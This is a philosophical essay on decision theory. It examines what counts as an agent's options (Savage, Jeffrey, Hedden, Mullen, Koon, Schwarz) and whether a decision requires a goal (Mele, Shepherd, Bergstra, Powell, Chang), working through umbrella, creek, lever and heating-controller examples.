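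## What counts as an option, and does the theory say?

The rules of roulette list the bets you can place, but *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) points out that nobody gives us such a list outside the casino. The umbrella table had two rows because whoever drew it up thought of two things the walker might do. Her credences and utilities didn't specify the rows, yet the advice depends on which rows are listed.

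Suppose we add a row for "take a dry walk without an umbrella". The walker may well take such a walk, since she thinks the probability of no rain is 0.4. If we weight each outcome by its probability given that she takes this walk, she is certain to be dry and free, so the new row has an expected utility of 10. Taking the umbrella still has an expected utility of only 5, so the advice is now to leave it. But the new row clearly shouldn't count as an option, because she doesn't choose the weather.

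In other cases it is harder to say who is cheating. Hedden discusses a professor invited to write an article for a prestigious volume. The best outcome is that she accepts and writes the article, and the worst is that she accepts and never writes it, which she expects to happen if she accepts. Suppose these outcomes have utilities of 10 and 0, declining has a utility of 5, and her credence that she would write the article if she accepted is 0.1.

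| Options listed | Expected utilities | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| accept / decline | 1 / 5 | decline |
| accept and write / accept and don't write / decline | 10 / 0 / 5 | accept and write |

Her beliefs and desires are the same in both rows. Nobody is stopping her from writing the article, so the longer list doesn't seem to include anything impossible. But she can't follow both pieces of advice, and we need a reason to prefer one list to the other.

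### Savage's acts

Savage's theory does generate a list of acts, because it counts every function from states to outcomes as an act. Philosophers often call this the *rectangular field assumption*. The umbrella problem has two states and three outcomes, so it has 3 × 3 = 9 acts. Here are four of them.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take the umbrella** | dry, encumbered | dry, encumbered | 5 |
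| **Leave the umbrella** | wet | dry, free | 4 |
| **Perfect walk** | dry, free | dry, free | 10 |
| **Backwards walk** | dry, free | wet | 6 |

On the backwards walk, she stays dry in the rain without an umbrella and gets soaked if the weather is fine. She would presumably consider this impossible, but Savage requires her to rank it with the others. If we describe the outcomes more fully, some of the functions become contradictory. For example, one would assign "soaked by the rain" to the state in which it doesn't rain.

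Savage needs these strange acts because he measures credences and utilities through bets, and the walker has to be able to stake any prize on any event. If we knew only how she ranked taking and leaving the umbrella, many different credences and utilities would fit her ranking.

But the nine functions can't all be options. If they were, the rule would always recommend the perfect walk, which has the best outcome in every state. The walker would then never have a reason to take an umbrella, however likely she thought rain was.

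Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, says that Savage and Jeffrey both say little about which of the things an agent ranks are options. On his reading, a ranking gives advice only with the further norm that an agent should choose an *option* to which she prefers no other option. Jeffrey's agents rank propositions, including ones about the distant past. Hedden's example is the proposition that somebody discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. It has a very high expected utility, but there is no sense in which anyone ought to bring it about now. Jeffrey himself restricts acts to propositions the agent has the power to make true.

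### What she can do and what she thinks she can do

Hedden's example of Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast-flowing creek, raises a problem for the view that an agent's options are simply the things she can do. Jane is in fact able to ford the creek, which would save her a detour, but she seriously doubts that she can. Fording it includes reaching the other side, so its expected utility is an average over only those outcomes in which the current doesn't sweep her away. By the rule, she should therefore ford it, however likely she thinks she is to drown in the attempt.

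We could instead count as an option whatever Jane *believes* she can do. Fording the creek is then no longer an option for her, because she doubts she can do it. But if she were confident and mistaken, the rule might require her to do something impossible. Hedden objects that this would be poor guidance, and that we couldn't reasonably criticise her for failing to follow it.

Belief also seems too weak a requirement. Mullen imagines two levers that each deliver $100 when pulled, one of which jams half the time. Pulling either lever is worth $100, so the rule is indifferent between them, but any sensible person would pull the reliable one. The same problem arises if the chance of jamming is only 1 per cent. Mullen concludes that an agent has to be *certain* she can perform each of her options.

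Combining the two ideas doesn't work either. Suppose an agent faces three levers, and her options are the ones that she can pull and is certain she can pull. She can pull levers A and B but not C. She is certain that she can pull B and C but not A. Pulling A or C would be wonderful, while pulling B would be terrible. Only B passes both tests, so on this account she ought to pull B. As Mullen says, this is clearly wrong, since she could pull a better lever, A, and thinks she could pull another better one, C.

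Hedden has a different objection. If Jane is confident of crossing, and a second hiker in exactly the same state of mind faces a creek she can't ford, then the two have different options on the combined account. They might therefore get different advice, although neither could tell which advice applied to her. Hedden concludes that an agent's options should depend only on her beliefs and desires.

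### Decisions as options

Hedden suggests that an agent's options are decisions. At a given time, they are a complete set of mutually exclusive propositions of the form "the agent decides now to do such-and-such", each of which the agent is able to bring about. Jane can decide to ford the creek even if she can't ford it. On this view, the possibility of drowning counts against that option, because she may well drown if she decides to cross.

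This also helps with the professor's case. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that you can't make a decision that you believe would be ineffective. If so, she can't decide to accept and write the article, because she believes she wouldn't write it. Even if she could, the decision would be worth only about 0.1 × 10 = 1, assuming it wouldn't improve her chances of writing. Both lists would then lead to the advice to decline.

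Another advantage of treating decisions as options is that it accounts for the consequences of deciding itself. In another of Hedden's cases, you would rather stay at home than go to church, but you believe that God punishes people who decide to stay at home and spares those who oversleep. If you think oversleeping is the most likely way you would miss church, *staying at home* has a high expected utility, but *deciding* to stay at home does not. The expected utility of deciding seems to be what you should consider when making up your mind.

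Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar case. Deciding to run for Congress might make his wife angry, but running might not, because she might get excited about the campaign. He thinks her anger at the decision is irrelevant to whether he should run. But he can't deliberately run without deciding to, so her anger seems to be a real reason against choosing to run, even if it later fades.

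More seriously, outside forces can prevent decisions too. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Hedden considers a demon who monitors your brain and will strike you down if you are about to make a certain decision. You can't make this decision, but you could if you were in exactly the same state of mind without the demon. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone disrupted in this way.

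Koon's *Options Must Be External* (2020) gives a case in which this reply seems wrong. A man with some savings could decide to invest them, to buy lottery tickets or to jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to him, a guardian angel would intervene if he were about to choose the woodchipper. He buys lottery tickets, so the angel does nothing. Surely we can still criticise him for not investing the money. According to Koon, Hedden later limited his reply to cases where the demon blocks the option that seems best to the agent. But if an imp were blocking only the investment, it would still be irrational to jump into the woodchipper rather than buy the tickets.

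Koon also gives a general argument against combining two of Hedden's requirements: that an agent can carry out each of her options, and that her options depend only on her state of mind. Any person at any moment could have a duplicate in the same state of mind who is about to be killed by a bus. Doing anything takes time, even making a decision, so the duplicate can't do anything and has no options. But if options depend only on state of mind, the original has the same options as the duplicate, so she has none either. The two requirements together imply that nobody ever has any options.

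Mullen escapes this argument by giving up the other requirement. He says an agent's options are normally the decisions she is *certain* she can make, whether or not she actually can. To avoid telling people to do the impossible, he changes the rule so that an agent ought to do as much as she can of the best option. If the best option is to decide to pull a lever, and a demon would stop her from deciding, there is nothing she ought to do.

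Someone might also be uncertain whether she can make a particular decision. Brenda, for example, thinks a demon might strike her down if she were about to decide to ford a creek. For such cases Mullen adds conditional options, such as "if Brenda were able to decide to ford the creek, she would decide to ford it". This is hard to see as something Brenda does, and Mullen acknowledges that such options are not like actions.

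### Trying

Instead of decisions, we could evaluate attempts. Suppose I offer you $10 for wiggling your left index finger ten minutes from now, or $100 for wiggling your right one, but your right finger is paralysed and may not recover in time. Pollock points out that if the options are the wiggles themselves, then by the rule you should choose the right finger, even if it almost certainly won't recover. If the options are attempts, trying to wiggle the right finger is worth $100 times the probability of success, so it is better only if that probability is above 0.1.

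Pollock used to think we could solve the problem this way, but came to doubt that we can always try. If I show you a wooden block, burn it in front of you and then ask you to paint it red, nothing you could do would count as trying. The same is true if I only fooled you into thinking I had burned it. A decision also has to come before the action, if only by a few seconds, so when you decide, you can't be certain that you will still be able to try when the time comes.

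He therefore replaces expected utility with a more complicated measure. In his notation, the value of an action A is

P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing, given that you can try A)],

where EV stands for expected value, and doing nothing means performing none of the alternatives. For example, suppose you will get $10 whatever you do. Action A would bring you another $10, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that you will be able to try it. Action B would certainly bring you another $1. If we simply multiplied the total payoff by the chance of being able to try, A would be worth 0.5 × $20 = $10 and B would be worth $11. But A is clearly the better choice. On Pollock's measure, A is worth 0.5 × ($20 − $10) = $5 and B is worth $11 − $10 = $1.

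Pollock proves that this amounts to comparing policies of the form "try to do A if you can try to do A". An agent who is uncertain about her abilities can use this measure, because it includes the probability that she can try to do A. But he takes the list of alternatives as given, and we need to know what it means to be able to try before we can assign that probability.

Pollock also found in conversation that some decision theorists were unmoved by his counterexamples. They regard decision theory as abstract mathematics, which leaves open what its "actions" are. Pollock does not object, but says that decision theory is then not a theory of rational choice until we add "a second theory" about what those actions are. This seems right, and all these authors are arguing about that second theory.

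### Movements of the body

Since Koon rejects the requirement that options depend only on the agent's state of mind, he sees no reason to restrict options to decisions. He suggests that an option should specify what the agent does, over a short interval, with every muscle and mental faculty she consciously controls. Setting off for Damascus with the left foot first is then a different option from setting off with the right. If someone can't deliberately move her hand six micrometres rather than seven, the two movements aren't different options for her.

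These options are mutually exclusive, and there is only one way to list them, so an agent shouldn't get conflicting advice. But there are far too many to write down. Koon accepts this and points out that Hedden's account has the same problem, because every way of positioning the body corresponds to a different decision.

But people can be uncertain whether their muscles will work. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) is nearly sure that he can raise his arms, but thinks there is a small chance that they have just become paralysed. Suppose he gives paralysis a probability of 0.01 and a utility of −1,000, and nothing else matters to him. If he raises his arms, they aren't paralysed, so raising them has an expected utility of 0. If he doesn't raise them, they might be paralysed, so keeping them down has an expected utility of about −10. By the rule, he should raise his arms, as though this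 would protect him from paralysis. This is the same mistake as telling Jane to ford the creek, and it arises even for simple movements.

### Too much information, or too little

Schwarz thinks many of these difficulties come from a conflict between two demands. An option should contain no information about the world that the agent lacks, and it should distinguish the act it represents from every other act she could perform.

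In easy cases we can satisfy both. Suppose you find a shrub of blueberries, but for all you know they might be poisonous tutsan berries. "Eat a blueberry" contains too much information, because it implies that you won't be poisoned. "Eat something" contains too little, because it covers both eating a berry and eating the cracker in your bag. "Eat a berry from this shrub" seems about right.

David Lewis defined an agent's options as the most specific propositions she can make true at will. Schwarz argues on his blog that this can't be right. If I can make it true that I raise my hand, I can also make true the more specific proposition that I raise my hand and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, since Caesar did cross it. By the same reasoning, my options under Lewis's definition would specify every fact I can't affect, including whether the berries on a shrub are poisonous.

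The demands conflict in one of Jeffrey's examples. An experienced marksman aiming at a distant target adjusts his posture to the wind and to the quality of his rifle. He could hold the rifle in thousands of slightly different ways, and he controls which one he adopts. "He shoots at the target" doesn't distinguish between them. A description of the exact torque in each of his joints would, but he doesn't know those torques. Suppose somebody offered him a prize for adopting one particular set of torques. If adopting that set were one of his options, the rule would imply that he was irrational for failing to win the prize. So no description that he knows to be accurate is specific enough to single out what he does.

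Schwarz argues that what the marksman wants and what he knows about the wind rationally explain why he points the rifle in one direction rather than another, so he doesn't just choose to shoot at the target and leave the rest to reflexes. Treating the options as decisions doesn't help either. The marksman may decide to hit the target, but this is as vague as before. If he also decides, in some sense, on a particular set of torques, he doesn't know which set.

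Schwarz's own solution is to invent propositions that don't describe anything. He starts with a robot that moves by sending commands to its motors. For each command, we add a tag to the propositions to which the robot assigns probabilities. One tag, L*, doesn't mean "I move left" or anything else. But the robot can learn what usually happens when it chooses L*, for example that it moves left with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is.

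Suppose that moving left would take the robot to a charger, which is worth 10, and that choosing another tag, R*, is worth 6. If choosing L* gives a 0.8 probability of moving left, L* is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the robot should choose it. If the robot learns that the floor is slippery, that probability might fall to 0.5. L* would then be worth only 5, and the robot should choose R*. There can be a tag for every command, so the tags distinguish every available act, and they contain no information about floors or chargers.

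He thinks we should model people the same way. When a person chooses a tag, the choice produces what he calls a *control state*, which moves her body, directs her attention or commits her to a plan. The marksman can have thousands of tags without knowing anything about torques.

We could also use these tags to identify which of Savage's acts are options. If the robot knows that choosing L* would take it to the charger on a dry floor but leave it where it is on a slippery one, then L* corresponds to a particular function from states to outcomes. Functions that don't correspond to any tag aren't options. But to list the tags, we first have to know which control states the agent has. Schwarz also still has to deal with the demon who prevents certain decisions. He is inclined to set such cases aside and apply decision theory only to agents with full control over their decisions. The conditions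 for applying the theory then involve a notion of control.

### Is it circular to call options decisions?

Explaining the options in a decision problem as decisions may seem suspicious. Hedden defines neither "decides" nor "able", and says he doesn't want to commit to any particular account of what it takes to be able to make a decision.

This isn't necessarily a fault. He wants to know what we should evaluate, and one can answer that by pointing to decisions without defining them. Wedgwood did something similar when he took the idea of a choice from the philosophy of mind. But we then can't learn from decision theory what a decision is, because the theory leaves the term undefined.

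Schwarz defines a decision as a state whose role is to control the agent's behaviour in accordance with her beliefs and desires. On his account, a decision is available if some possible variation in her beliefs and desires would lead to it, and she can do something, in the sense that matters to decision theory, if some available decision would bring it about.

We can apply this to the learning controller if we treat its estimates as beliefs and its target of 20 degrees as a desire. When the room is at 18 degrees, it sends the signal that turns the heater on. With a target of 15 degrees, it would have sent the other signal. So both signals are available, and each controls the switch in accordance with the estimates and the target. This is harder to apply to the fixed-rule controller, which has no estimates. An engineer could change its threshold from 19 to 15, but we would have to decide whether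 a threshold is a belief, a desire or neither.

This definition explains what a decision is without using the word "decision" or "option", so it isn't circular, but it relies on the concepts of belief, desire and control. It is also vague about which variations are possible. Schwarz mentions someone with severe arachnophobia, who would touch the spider on the wall if she wanted to. Whether she can decide to touch it depends on whether wanting to is a possible variation of her desires, and he doesn't say whether it is.

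Philosophers who use decision theory to say what beliefs and desires are could accept Schwarz's definition and add decisions to their account, so that we understand beliefs, desires and decisions through their relations to one another. That would be a respectable position, but the relations would have to include the one between a control state and the movement it causes, and neither Savage's axioms nor von Neumann and Morgenstern's cover that relation.

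### What kind of "can"?

All these accounts rely at some point on what an agent can do, can decide or can try to do, or on what she thinks she can. But "can" has several meanings. Mullen gives the example of someone about to roll a die. Nothing prevents her from rolling a six, so in one sense she can. In the same sense, she can open a safe when she doesn't know the combination. But neither is an option for her.

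We therefore need a stronger kind of ability, but it isn't obvious what this would be. The philosopher J. L. Austin described a skilled golfer who misses a putt. Some people would say he could have sunk it, since he usually does in similar circumstances. On this view, an ability requires an opportunity and a reasonable rate of success when one tries. Others would say his failure shows that he couldn't have sunk it in exactly those circumstances. On this view, an ability requires only that one would succeed if one tried. Mullen says either view will do for his purposes.

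Both views, however, explain ability in terms of trying, and on Mullen's account trying is what happens when a decision guides an action. This is harmless if we only want to know whether someone can sink a putt. But if we want to say what a decision is by looking at an agent's options, the explanation becomes circular when we explain her options by her abilities, her abilities by what would happen if she tried, and trying by her decisions.

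The axioms about preferences don't determine which functions are options. Two walkers could rank all nine of Savage's functions the same way, along with all the bets and lotteries we might offer them. They have the same credence in rain and the same utilities. One has an umbrella by the door, and the other knows that hers is in a locked office across town. Only the first can take an umbrella, but since their preferences are the same, either both satisfy the axioms or neither does.

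Perhaps the states should include where each umbrella is. We could then infer from the second walker's bets that she thinks hers is in the office. But to conclude that taking it isn't one of her options, we also need to know that she can't pick up an umbrella from the other side of town. We could add another state for that, and she could bet on it too. We would then know how confident she is that she can take the umbrella, but not what has to be true of a person and an umbrella for the person to be able to take it.

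## Can there be a decision without a goal?

If an agent's options are decisions, as Hedden suggests, we need a definition of a decision. Philosophers of action, a computer scientist and an engineer have proposed definitions, none of which mentions utility. But a definition that leaves out utility can still include a goal under another name, such as "intention", "reason" or "objective".

### Settling what to do

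In *Deciding*, Mele (2021), like Wedgwood, holds that deciding to do something is forming an intention to do it, which he describes as a single, momentary mental act. The thinking that comes first is not part of the decision. If the walker dithers at her door for five minutes, she decides at the instant she forms the intention to take her umbrella. An earlier book by Mele, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Aspects of Agency*, describes this as settling upon an action. People also acquire intentions without deciding anything. When the walker comes home, she intends to unlock her door, but she was never unsure whether to.

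Whether this brings back a goal depends on what an intention is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson at first thought that talking about intentions only redescribes actions in terms of desires and beliefs. On this view, saying that the walker took her umbrella with the intention of staying dry means that she favoured actions that would keep her dry and believed that taking the umbrella was one. Favouring actions of a certain kind is very close to having a goal, so on Davidson's early view the definition hasn't removed the goal.

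Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, rejects this kind of reduction. He argues that people are planning creatures, who sometimes settle in advance on one of several options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. Suppose a walker has two equally good routes to a friend's house, and on Monday she settles on the river path for Saturday. Her desires and beliefs favoured neither route, so her intention can't simply consist of them. But the intention changes what she does before Saturday, because she stops comparing the routes and asks her friend to meet her on the bridge.

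An intention is still a goal in the broad sense, because taking the river path is now a condition that her behaviour serves. If she finds the gate locked on Saturday, she will look for another way onto the path. So if Mele is right, every decision *produces* a goal. It doesn't follow that she needed an earlier goal that favoured the river path, and in this example she had none.

### What guides a decision before the agent makes it?

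*Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd 2014) raises a problem for the claim that deciding is something we do. With six seconds left in a 1987 basketball game, Magic Johnson had an open shot. He decided to wait, and four seconds later he made a hook shot from much closer. An intention guided the hook shot. He knew what he was trying to do and could adjust his movements to match.

Nothing similar seems to have guided his decision to wait. If he had already intended to decide to wait, he might as well have intended to wait, and there would have been nothing left to decide. At most he intended to decide *what to do*, and any decision would have fulfilled that intention. Wanting to do whatever was best wouldn't have guided him either, because he still had to work out what was best. His preferences might also have changed while he was thinking. Dietrich and List point out that deliberation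 can alter the reasons on which a person's preferences depend, for example when picturing an option reveals something unpleasant about it.

The philosopher Hugh McCann says that someone who decides thereby intends to decide exactly as she does. Shepherd replies that it is then a mystery how she controls the formation of *this* intention. Another response is to accept that we don't control our decisions. Galen Strawson compares most decisions to reflexes that come at the end of a train of thought.

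Shepherd's own solution compares deliberation to dancing. A woman dancing freely to a band doesn't plan each swivel of her hips, but the swivels are intentional, because her intention to dance, along with what she hears and sees, guides them. Shepherd thinks deliberation is also a skill. We learn how to imagine, compare and question, and we learn to form an intention when the moment seems right. While the agent attends to a particular plan, she recognises that it is time to adopt it. Her intention to decide what to do then leads her to form a new intention, which takes its content from that plan.

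On this account, a person can decide on something without first intending to decide on that particular thing. Mele agrees, and uses ordinary decisions as counterexamples to the principle that we do intentionally only what we intend to do. But Shepherd's account still requires a more general intention to decide what to do, and he also says that goals drive deliberation. He imagines a system that can represent many kinds of things and combine them into new thoughts, but whose thoughts are triggered at random. He would call such thinking mind-wandering at best.

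His example of someone who does deliberate is Dave, who is looking at a wall of milk jugs. Dave would enjoy whole milk on his cereal, but he also wants to lose weight, and he has promised his wife that he will stop buying it. If he had none of these concerns, he would have nothing to deliberate about. But because the concerns conflict, they don't settle which milk he should buy. Shepherd's agents therefore need goals to have a decision to make, even when those goals don't determine what to choose.

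### Putting it on record

*Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (Bergstra, 2018) gives a longer account of the theory to which the definition in *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* belongs. It defines a decision as a tuple (a list of components of specified types), a common form of definition in computer science. Besides the role, intention and expectation that the earlier definition required, the tuple also includes a time and place, input data, a protocol and the people the decision affects.

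It also includes a "decision outcome", a lasting record such as a written plan or a verdict, which has effects only if somebody acts on it. This is different from an outcome in the umbrella table. Bergstra calls a concept "almost primitive" if defining it amounts to renaming a simpler concept and adding a requirement or two, as when a dealer calls a used car for sale an "occasion". He thinks the decision outcome is almost primitive, since it is just a kind of result. A decision is not, because defining it takes the whole tuple. In one of his shorter definitions, an agent takes a decision by giving a proposed decision outcome the status of an actual one.

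Bergstra then doesn't count merely selecting from a fixed set of options as a decision. If a committee picks the best of several applicants and a board then appoints her, the committee makes a choice and the board takes a decision. He concludes that decision theory is about choosing, which he treats as a primitive concept. By this standard, the umbrella table doesn't represent a decision, and decision theory can't supply the concept of one. But Bergstra gets this result partly by stipulating what "decision" means, and he asks readers to set aside their earlier intuitions about the word.

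Bergstra removes utilities and menus from his account of decisions but keeps goals. He says people take decisions in order to bring about the effects they expect, and he uses this to distinguish decisions from mere choices. Computer scientists call the halting problem "undecidable" because no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Bergstra objects to the word because a program that sorted other programs into two classes, with no intended effects, would be choosing rather than deciding. He also thinks we can't judge how good a decision is without knowing the decider's intentions.

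The goal need not be personal, however. Bergstra counts it as a decision when a minister declares a couple married, since the minister could have refused. A minister who didn't care whether this couple married could presumably still take the decision, because the intention would come with the office. There also doesn't have to be a problem to solve. *Decision Taking for Selling Thread Startup* (2012) contrasts decision taking with problem solving on this point.

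Bergstra also suggests that events can be decisions to different degrees, from 1 if they have every component down to 0 if there is only a record. An event with no intention behind it might then be a decision to some degree, but he doesn't assign weights to the components, so we can't say how much.

### Information we control

*What is a decision?* (Powell, 2026) comes closer to leaving goals out. Powell, an engineer, is astonished that there is no agreed definition of a decision, and he defines it as information that we control. He separates what an agent already knows from new information that changes what it knows, and divides the new information into decisions, which the agent controls, and information from outside. If a dispatcher sends a truck to the coast, her instruction is a decision, while a report of a traffic jam is outside information.

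Other definitions that Powell discusses are narrower. The philosopher Harald Ofstad said in 1961 that to decide is to deliberate about alternatives and then judge what one ought to do. The decision analyst Ron Howard defined a decision as "an irrevocable allocation of resources" to exclude merely thinking about a choice. Powell objects that this also excludes planning. He wants to count a route from Google Maps as a decision, even though it may change with the traffic before anyone follows it.

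Powell's definition does not mention a goal, and the fixed-rule heating controller seems to meet the definition, since it receives a temperature from outside and sends out a signal of its own.

But the thermometer produces information too, turning the temperature of the room into a reading much as the controller turns the reading into a signal. If the controller controls its signal, it isn't obvious why the thermometer doesn't control its reading. Calling the controller the agent and the thermometer part of its surroundings would pick out the agent before we have found any decisions.

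We might instead call something controlled if somebody could change it to get a result they want. Powell does something like this in practice. On a tour of an Amazon warehouse, he looked for anything that could be different and treated each one as the result of a decision. He says the important thing is to notice every way we can "control or modify a process to achieve an objective". So he relies on goals when he looks for decisions, even though the definition doesn't mention them.

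### Soup tins

Goals thus reappear in some form in each of these accounts. Examples may work better than definitions, if we can find decisions that no goal or preference settles.

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discuss a shopper who wants one tin of Campbell's soup from a row of identical tins and doesn't care which. They say we *choose* when differences in our preferences determine what we take, a definition Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, and we *pick* when we are indifferent. Picking is very common. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that we can also pick between things that aren't identical, if we don't know how they differ or the differences don't matter to us.

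Some economists deny that a person can choose between actions when she is indifferent between their results. *Choice and Indifference* (2010) rejects this view because it can't accommodate decision problems in which several actions are equally good. Defenders of the view might reply that a shopper faced with equally good tins decides only to take a tin, and doesn't decide which one her hand reaches for. *The Concept of Picking* lends this reply some support, since it describes picking as falling back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons.

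This may be true of many trips to the supermarket, but not of the walker who settled on the river path, since she formed a plan and arranged a meeting around it. Shepherd thinks even a quick pick can be a decision, though it needn't be. The shopper may simply find herself intending to take the third tin. But Shepherd says she decides if she notices that it doesn't matter which tin she takes, attends to the third, and treats the fact that it doesn't matter as a sign that she can settle on it.

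So a person can decide on an option without preferring it to the alternatives. But the shopper does want soup, which is why she is picking a tin at all.

### Options that cannot be ranked

The man who couldn't decide between the army and the church differs from the shopper because an extra $500 a year in the army didn't settle the matter. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) thinks that options like his are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Picking arbitrarily is fine for soup but seems wrong in cases like this, as *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* observes.

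*Randomization vs. Selection* shows that someone who keeps randomising between options she can't compare may also lose money. Suppose the man tosses a coin whenever he has the chance to swap one career for another that he can't rank against it. He starts in the better-paid army post. Sooner or later he swaps it for the church, and then swaps the church for the ordinary army post. He would now pay, say, $100 to get the better-paid post back. After paying, he is where he began but $100 poorer, and the offers can start again.

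He can avoid this by deliberately selecting one career, such as the church, and sticking to it. His ranking of the careers gives him no reason to select the church rather than the army, and his preference for more money only gives him a reason to stop tossing coins. He therefore needs to make a decision that his preferences don't determine.

Chang thinks that in such cases we can create our own reasons by committing ourselves to one option. Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions* quotes her as saying that this is how we make ourselves who we are. Ullmann-Margalit uses the term "opting" for decisions likely to change a person's beliefs and utilities significantly. After ten years as a clergyman, the man might rank the church far above the army. But he didn't have this ranking when he decided, and ten years in the army might have given him the opposite one.

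In both accounts, the goal that would have settled the decision comes after it. But the man also had goals beforehand. Chang argues that any plausible theory of practical reason must be based on comparing the alternatives, and the man could compare the careers, and find the choice hard, only because he already cared about some of what each offered.

### Keeping to a rule

People also decide by following rules. The shopper might adopt a rule of always taking the left-hand tin. She has no preference for left-hand tins, although she may want to save time. The reviewer of Ullmann-Margalit's work calls adopting such a rule a second-order decision, a decision about how to make decisions. Powell also recognises a class of methods that turn information directly into a decision without optimising anything. Chess players do this when they play a memorised opening. The fixed-rule controller does too,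 although its engineer presumably had a reason for choosing 19 degrees.

A harder case is someone who keeps her promises whatever the results. If we say that her goal is to keep her promises, we could also say that the fixed-rule controller has the goal of having the switch on whenever the temperature is below 19 degrees, and that a falling stone has the goal of falling. If we attribute goals this loosely, every decision has a goal, but so does everything else.

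If conforming to a rule isn't enough for having a goal, then the promise-keeper can decide to keep a promise without aiming at any result beyond keeping it. But suppose she has promised to meet a friend at noon. To keep that promise, she has to find out when the bus leaves and take a taxi if it doesn't come. Arriving by noon is then a goal in an ordinary sense. The fixed-rule controller never acquires a goal in this way, because following its rule takes only one step.

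Preferences can also influence how people follow a rule that overrides them. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) describes someone who takes only options he can justify. He prefers a moderately risky selfish option to both a safe donation and a risky one. When the only alternative is the safe donation, he can take the selfish option and claim to like risk. When the only alternative is the risky donation, he can claim to be cautious. When all three are available, neither excuse works, and he may donate to avoid looking selfish. If he chooses the safe donation, he violates Sen's property alpha, because he turned down the same donation when the menu was smaller. No single ranking of the three options fits these choices, but his excuses still reflect his preference for the selfish option.

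### An agent with no goals at all

All the human examples have a goal in the background. This could be because decisions presuppose goals, or only because people have so many goals.

Suppose a creature that is indifferent between all outcomes forms an intention to walk left. If it stops at the first obstacle, or turns right a moment later for no reason, it is hard to see what it settled, and it seems more like Shepherd's system with the random trigger. If it finds a way round the obstacle and keeps walking left, it has acquired a goal. On Mele's definition, then, no agent could make decisions and remain without goals.

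This is weaker than saying that a decision requires a prior goal. The creature's first decision might have been a pure pick, and perhaps the creature only needed to be capable of taking on a goal. Shepherd would disagree, because he thinks a decision comes from an intention to decide what to do, which the creature would need first. He argues that without that intention we can't explain how the creature controlled its decision. Someone who accepted Strawson's view that decisions are usually more like reflexes wouldn't think there was any control to explain.

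The soup tin example shows that a decision doesn't require a preference between the options. But it doesn't settle this disagreement, because the shopper has plenty of other goals, so her case is no evidence about creatures that have none. The fixed-rule controller might be such evidence if it makes decisions. But to classify its signals as decisions, we would have to know what it controls, and Powell's definition gives no way to find out.

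### Defining decisions and goals together

We may be wrong to look for a definition that puts one concept first. In *A hermeneutic net for agency*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt, 2023) suggests analysing "action", "decision", "goal" and many related concepts at the same time. He wants concepts good enough for designing AI systems that do what people want, and thinks our present ones are too confused.

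The difficulty he describes is that we can't finish improving one concept before starting on others. Suppose we say that an agent makes a decision when it selects an action. To improve our concept of a decision, we need a better concept of an action, and improving that will raise questions about agents and goals.

Benson-Tilsen therefore recommends a rough analysis of each. For "action", we would collect clear examples and borderline cases, see what the existing formal definitions miss, and ask whether we could do without the concept. Once the analysis was good enough to help with "decision", we would turn to that, and later revise both. He thinks there is no single direction in which concepts become more fundamental. He also warns that if we avoid a confusing concept, we may end up using it under another name. This is roughly what happened when we tried to apply Powell's definition.

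Benson-Tilsen says the method is untested. One reader objected to explaining concepts like agency in terms of each other, and said we should instead use established fields such as causal inference and learning theory.

Bergstra finds his own theory circular, because an agent has to be able to take decisions before it can be the decider in any particular one. He compares this to a country and its inhabitants, which we have to define at the same time, and admits that he doesn't know how to remove the circularity.

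Simultaneous definitions can work like simultaneous equations. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 doesn't determine *x*. If we add *x* − *y* = 2, then *x* must be 6 and *y* 4, although neither equation gives *x* except in terms of *y*. But if we add 2*x* + 2*y* = 20 instead, we learn nothing new.

Suppose we define decisions as whatever an agent does in pursuit of its goals, and goals as whatever an agent's decisions pursue. These definitions are like the second pair of equations. We could say that the stream decides to carry off the lightest pebble and has the goal of doing so, and both definitions would be satisfied.

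To rule this out, we need a further claim that we can check without already knowing what the goals and decisions are. For example, we might add that a system with a goal changes what it does when its usual means stop working. Of the two heating controllers, only the learning one would pass this test, because it can adapt to an air conditioner. Its signals would therefore be the better candidates for decisions.

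The reader who wanted a connection to established fields therefore asked for something important, but even if we added one, "decision" and "goal" could still depend on each other. This circularity is a defect if we want to define decisions before introducing goals, but not if we only want to tell which systems have both.

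## Can agents pick out their own decisions from what they believe and want?

The definitions so far are for an outsider who wants to know whether something is a decision. An agent whose own model of the world contains no decisions has a different task. She would have to use her beliefs about what will happen and her preferences to work out which events are up to her. The learning controller is in the same position when nobody has marked the switch column in its log.

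An agent in Savage's theory couldn't pick out her own decisions from what she believes and wants, because Savage keeps acts separate from the events that she has credences about. Richard Jeffrey removed this separation in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), using mathematics largely developed by Ethan Bolker.

### Acts, states and outcomes as propositions

In Jeffrey's theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. The walker has a credence in "I take my umbrella" just as she has one in "it rains". Each proposition also has a *desirability*, which is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by her credences. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the cases we want to distinguish, the desirability of a proposition A is

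des(A) = P(S₁ given A) × des(A and S₁) + P(S₂ given A) × des(A and S₂) + …

Suppose the walker has a credence of 0.6 in rain, and thinks she is 50% likely to take her umbrella whether or not it rains. With the utilities from the first umbrella table, taking the umbrella has a desirability of 5 and leaving it has a desirability of 4, the same as their expected utilities. The weather also has a desirability, which is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 for no rain and 2.5 for rain.

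These last two figures make sense as desirabilities, which measure how welcome a piece of news would be, although they made no sense as advice when we swapped the acts and states in the table. Anyone planning a walk, for example, would rather hear that it will stay dry.

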